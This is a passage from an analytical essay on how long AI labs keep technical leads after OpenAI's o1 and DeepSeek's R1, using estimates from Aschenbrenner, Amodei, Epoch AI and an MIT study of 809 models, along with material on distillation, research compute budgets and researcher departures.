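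Aschenbrenner reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He estimated that better algorithms made training about 3.2 times as efficient every year. Because laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, he expected American companies to pull far ahead, with secrets worth as much to a rival as 10 to 100 times the compute. At that rate, it takes two years of secret advances to build a tenfold lead and four to build a hundredfold one. He estimated that chip export controls raised Chinese laboratories' costs perhaps threefold, and thought governments were guarding chips when algorithmic secrets mattered more.

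He also believed that companies could keep such secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of a breakthrough. Trading firms protect strategies that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation.

o1 is a fair test of his forecast, because he named reinforcement learning among the techniques that would set the leaders apart. The forecast has done badly so far, with lags still measured in months. Aschenbrenner could reply that he predicted a large lead only if companies improved their security, and that he expected them to leak their breakthroughs within two years. Hendrycks did suspect that some details of o1 had spread through conversations in San Francisco, though a detailed leak to DeepSeek is unlikely. R1 does not refute the case for better security, but it shows a limit. Guarding the recipe achieves much less once a company has announced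 the result and sells access to the model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought R1 was weak evidence about leads in general because it came at an unusual moment. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. R1's final runs cost about $294,000, which is within that range. Any company with a strong pretrained model could therefore afford to train a reasoning model.

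Amodei called this a "crossover point" and predicted that it would soon pass. Companies were rushing to raise spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. After that, he expected, fewer companies would be able to produce good reasoning models. If Amodei is right, a new technique is easiest to copy just after its discovery, and compute protects the lead afterwards. He made the argument in support of export controls on chips, and his company competes with DeepSeek.

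### Amodei's prediction almost two years later

More companies make good reasoning models now than in January 2025, contrary to Amodei's prediction that the field would rapidly narrow. Mistral, MiniMax, Z.ai and Amazon have joined DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best proprietary models by only 64 days when Moonshot released its weights.

Frontier development has become expensive enough to exclude many companies. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) cites a recruiter's estimate that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pretraining. Tang Jie of Z.ai (Zhipu AI) has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. The largest gaps appear on harder and private tests, but on broad indices the average lag of open models has grown only from about three months to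 four.

Epoch AI suggests that the gap in ability has stayed steady because the gap in compute has too. Chinese laboratories have far less compute, but Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the ratio has not changed much. If so, Amodei may have been right that compute decides who keeps up, but wrong about how quickly the leaders would pull away. Training on the outputs of frontier models may also have helped followers stay close. Epoch AI expected the compute gap to grow in the near term, as American companies open data centres with millions of chips. Even Liang expects the United States to stay ahead for now, according to leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting discussed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

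### What explains differences between 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested statistically whether companies have lasting technical advantages. The three MIT researchers collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Their equation is

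log[y/(1 − y)] = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(C) + period + company + remainder,

where y is the score after a correction for guessing and C is the training compute. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the company term captures a developer's consistent advantage over small developers. The remainder covers everything else about a particular model.

Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side of the equation, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2 and would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. A company's advantage can be expressed as a multiple of compute by dividing the company term by 0.79 and raising 10 to that power. DeepSeek's 0.28 corresponds to using compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft's 1.41 to about 60 times. OpenAI's 0.81 would be about tenfold, but that estimate is so uncertain that it is compatible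 with no advantage.

Mertens and colleagues then examined what had changed between the best model early in their data and the best one at the end, and did the same for the smallest models that scored at least 15%. The figures below are changes in the left-hand side of the equation.

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
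| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Everything else about the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| **Total** | **+2.5** | **+0.1** |

The score at the frontier rose from 30.2% to 84.6% while training compute grew about 5,000-fold, which could by itself account for the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to scale and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

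Proprietary techniques mattered much more for small models. The compute needed to pass 15% fell about 50-fold, and proprietary techniques contributed about as much to this as shared progress. A company with valuable know-how evidently does not get the same benefit from it every time. Even after allowing for the developer and the release period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

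The study has an important gap as evidence about o1, because Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1. Their data did not cover the compute such models use when answering. When they added the ten back, frontier progress appeared to depend less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. The study also relies on outsiders' estimates of the training compute of the largest proprietary models, but its main results held without those models.

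The method would also tend to miss a lead as short as o1's. The equation uses periods of nine months to a year, so a technique that rivals copy within four months counts mostly as shared progress. The company term includes good data and skilled engineering as well as secrets. The results are therefore better evidence about lasting advantages than about the value of a secret before rivals copy it.

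### Reasoning training as extra compute

Epoch AI separately estimated the gain from reasoning training in terms of pretraining compute. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's models against their pretraining compute, then used the curve to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, it would have needed about nine times as much. Similar comparisons on MATH and a mock version of AIME gave gains of around tenfold. For Anthropic's move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimates of the gain ranged from 1 to 100 times, centred on about 10.

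The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on. But they also generate longer reasoning when they answer, which accounted for about half of the gain in the Claude comparison. The estimates depend on few data points and on guesses about which base model each reasoning model came from. The gain also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning helped very little with creative writing or with working out where a photograph was taken.

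The value of a technique is a poor guide to how long a company can keep it to itself. On mathematics and science, a company that alone had reasoning training would have had an advantage comparable to a tenfold lead in compute, which is roughly the lead that the top laboratories have over many of their followers. Yet DeepSeek, which had already trained V3-Base, could acquire the technique for a few hundred thousand dollars plus the cost of its experiments.

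### How followers manage with less compute

Followers can invent better techniques, copy the leaders' techniques, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch AI argues that each of these closes a gap only if it helps followers more than leaders.

A shortage of chips pushes companies to invent more efficient techniques, such as DeepSeek's GRPO and multi-head latent attention. But leading companies can afford more experiments and higher salaries. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most of the biggest advances, including the Transformer architecture and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

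Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, which would account for most of the four-month average lag.

Training on a leader's outputs looks like the most promising way for followers to catch up. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, these would contain 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. Epoch AI guesses that such data can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but probably not a tenfold one.

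Followers may also save on research by skipping experiments that the leaders have already shown to be unnecessary. At a closed meeting of Chinese researchers and investors on 26 January 2025, one participant estimated that a follower needs about a tenth of a pioneer's compute, and another said that followers can see "what the finish line looks like". The meeting's summary, which Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated in *DeepSeek*, gives no data for the estimate of a tenth. That estimate happens to match Epoch AI's estimate that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, but the o1 figure is a guess that assumes o1 was built on GPT-4o.

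Company accounts allow a partial check. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research compute that went to final training runs at OpenAI in 2024 and at two Chinese companies over twelve months spanning 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Left for experiments and other research |
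|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

MiniMax's larger share fits a follower that skips experiments, but it depends heavily on the company's video models. Without them, the share falls to about 12%, close to the other two.

In dollars, shown in the last column, OpenAI spent 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax on research other than final training runs. Followers can evidently build useful models with far less exploration than a pioneer, even if exploration takes up a similar share of their budgets. The figures do not show how much of the saving comes from learning what worked for other developers, because Z.ai and MiniMax also built cheaper and generally weaker models.

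### DeepSeek's team

Second Thoughts estimated that DeepSeek had 100 to 150 engineers when it released R1. Liang said the people behind V2, released in May 2024, were mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from top Chinese universities, and that none had returned from abroad. "There are no wizards," he said. If ordinary young graduates could match OpenAI, the talent needed to do so would have to be common.

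The team was more experienced than that suggests. Johnston and Zegart examined the careers of more than 200 DeepSeek researchers in 2025. Nearly all had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left the country for schooling or work, according to a summary in Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base*. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* reports that the 31 most important contributors averaged over 1,500 citations. A few prominent researchers raise that average. Johnston and Zegart's later update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, gives the group's earlier median as about 700, which is still a substantial record for young researchers.

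DeepSeek had also been working on relevant problems before o1. It had introduced GRPO seven months earlier, and *The DeepSeek Series* presents R1 as building on the efficiency work in the company's previous papers. The development of multi-head latent attention, which saves memory on long texts, shows what Liang meant by an organisation that can innovate. A young researcher came up with the idea out of curiosity, and DeepSeek formed a team that spent months making it work. Many companies employ people with good ideas, but fewer would give such an idea a team and months of computing.

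R1 suggests that some of the talent needed to build such a model is widespread and some is scarce. Many groups, including the university teams behind SimpleRL and TinyZero, seem to have the skills to do reinforcement learning on a ready-made base model. The ability to build something like V3-Base with limited chips is much rarer. Amodei considered V3 the real innovation and R1 less interesting as engineering.

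Meta had far more resources than DeepSeek but had still not released a comparable model, which shows that money and staff are not enough. An anonymous post quoted by Second Thoughts, allegedly from a Meta employee, described engineers frantically studying DeepSeek's work and blamed an organisation that had grown too large, though the source is weak. Other companies may have chosen to wait. Second Thoughts suggests that some wanted a more polished product, and that Anthropic may have lacked the servers to meet demand for a reasoning model.

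### Whether know-how leaves with people

A company's lead can rest on its people, but competitors can hire them. *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026) recounts how several of DeepSeek's best-known researchers left within a few months. Luo Fuli joined the phone maker Xiaomi in November 2025, and Wang Bingxuan went to Tencent at the end of that year. Ruan Chong moved to a self-driving company in January 2026, and Guo Daya, one of R1's main authors, joined ByteDance in April.

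These losses were small compared with the size of the team. DeepSeek's V4 report lists nearly 300 authors and marks ten core researchers as departed, according to 万 (2026) in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*. That is about 3%, though the departures affected four of the company's main lines of research. Liang nevertheless told investors that the company's greatest risk was failing to keep the team stable. DeepSeek has since given important employees stock options, and 冯 reports that few have left since its first outside funding round. The company is also growing, and in June 2026 it wanted to at least double the size of every department, according to Hale (2026) in *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*.

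ByteDance lost many more people. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left its main model team within a year, about 30 of them for Tencent. Such moves spread practical know-how that no paper contains, without any espionage. They also weaken Liang's claim that a team protects a company better than secrets do. That claim holds only if the advantage lies in how people work together, so that a competitor can't get it by hiring a few of them. One could test this by checking whether Xiaomi's and Tencent's models improved unusually quickly after the DeepSeek researchers arrived, but the published accounts of these moves don't cover that.

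### What four months is worth

The value of a four-month lead depends on how fast models improve. If better algorithms make training g times as efficient in a year, four months of progress are worth

g^(4/12)

times as much compute. The estimates of g differ a good deal.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain in four months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: compute needed halves every 8 months | 2.8× | 1.4× |
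| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 3.2× | 1.5× |
| Amodei, 2025 | About 4× | 1.6× |
| Core learning algorithms only, a sceptical estimate | About 1.3× | 1.1× |

The sceptical estimate comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which argues that the higher figures are misleading. According to the essay, Epoch AI's figure counts the growing benefit of one early switch to the Transformer as continuing progress, and Amodei's probably counts some hardware gains twice. The essay treats better data and reasoning training separately, so its own estimate does not cover everything a leader might discover.

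By any of these estimates, a follower four months behind on ordinary progress could make up the difference with at most 60% more compute. By contrast, a company that alone has a technique like reasoning training holds something like a tenfold advantage on suitable tasks until a rival works the technique out. The four months between o1 and R1 were therefore worth much more to OpenAI than four months of routine improvement, at least in mathematics, science and programming.

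A four-month lead could matter far more if AI takes over much of AI research. If a leading company's best models let it do research three times as fast, it would make a year's worth of progress in four months, which at Amodei's rate is a fourfold gain in efficiency instead of 1.6-fold. A follower that reached the same point four months later would speed up too, so it might stay four months behind, but the gap between the two companies' models would be much larger. If the leader also had ten times as many chips to run its AI researchers, the follower might not keep up. Amodei raised this possibility when he wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In April 2026 Epoch AI judged such gains to be perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing.

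Secrecy might work better than it did for o1 if a company used its best model only for its own research. The company would not have to announce what the model could do. Rivals would then have no published scores to aim at and no outputs to train on, two of the main things that helped them catch up with OpenAI.

Aschenbrenner worried about whether the leader would have time to make such systems safe. He thought a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin, enough for example to spend an extra six months on alignment research, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. A company four months ahead would lose its lead if it spent an extra six months on that research.
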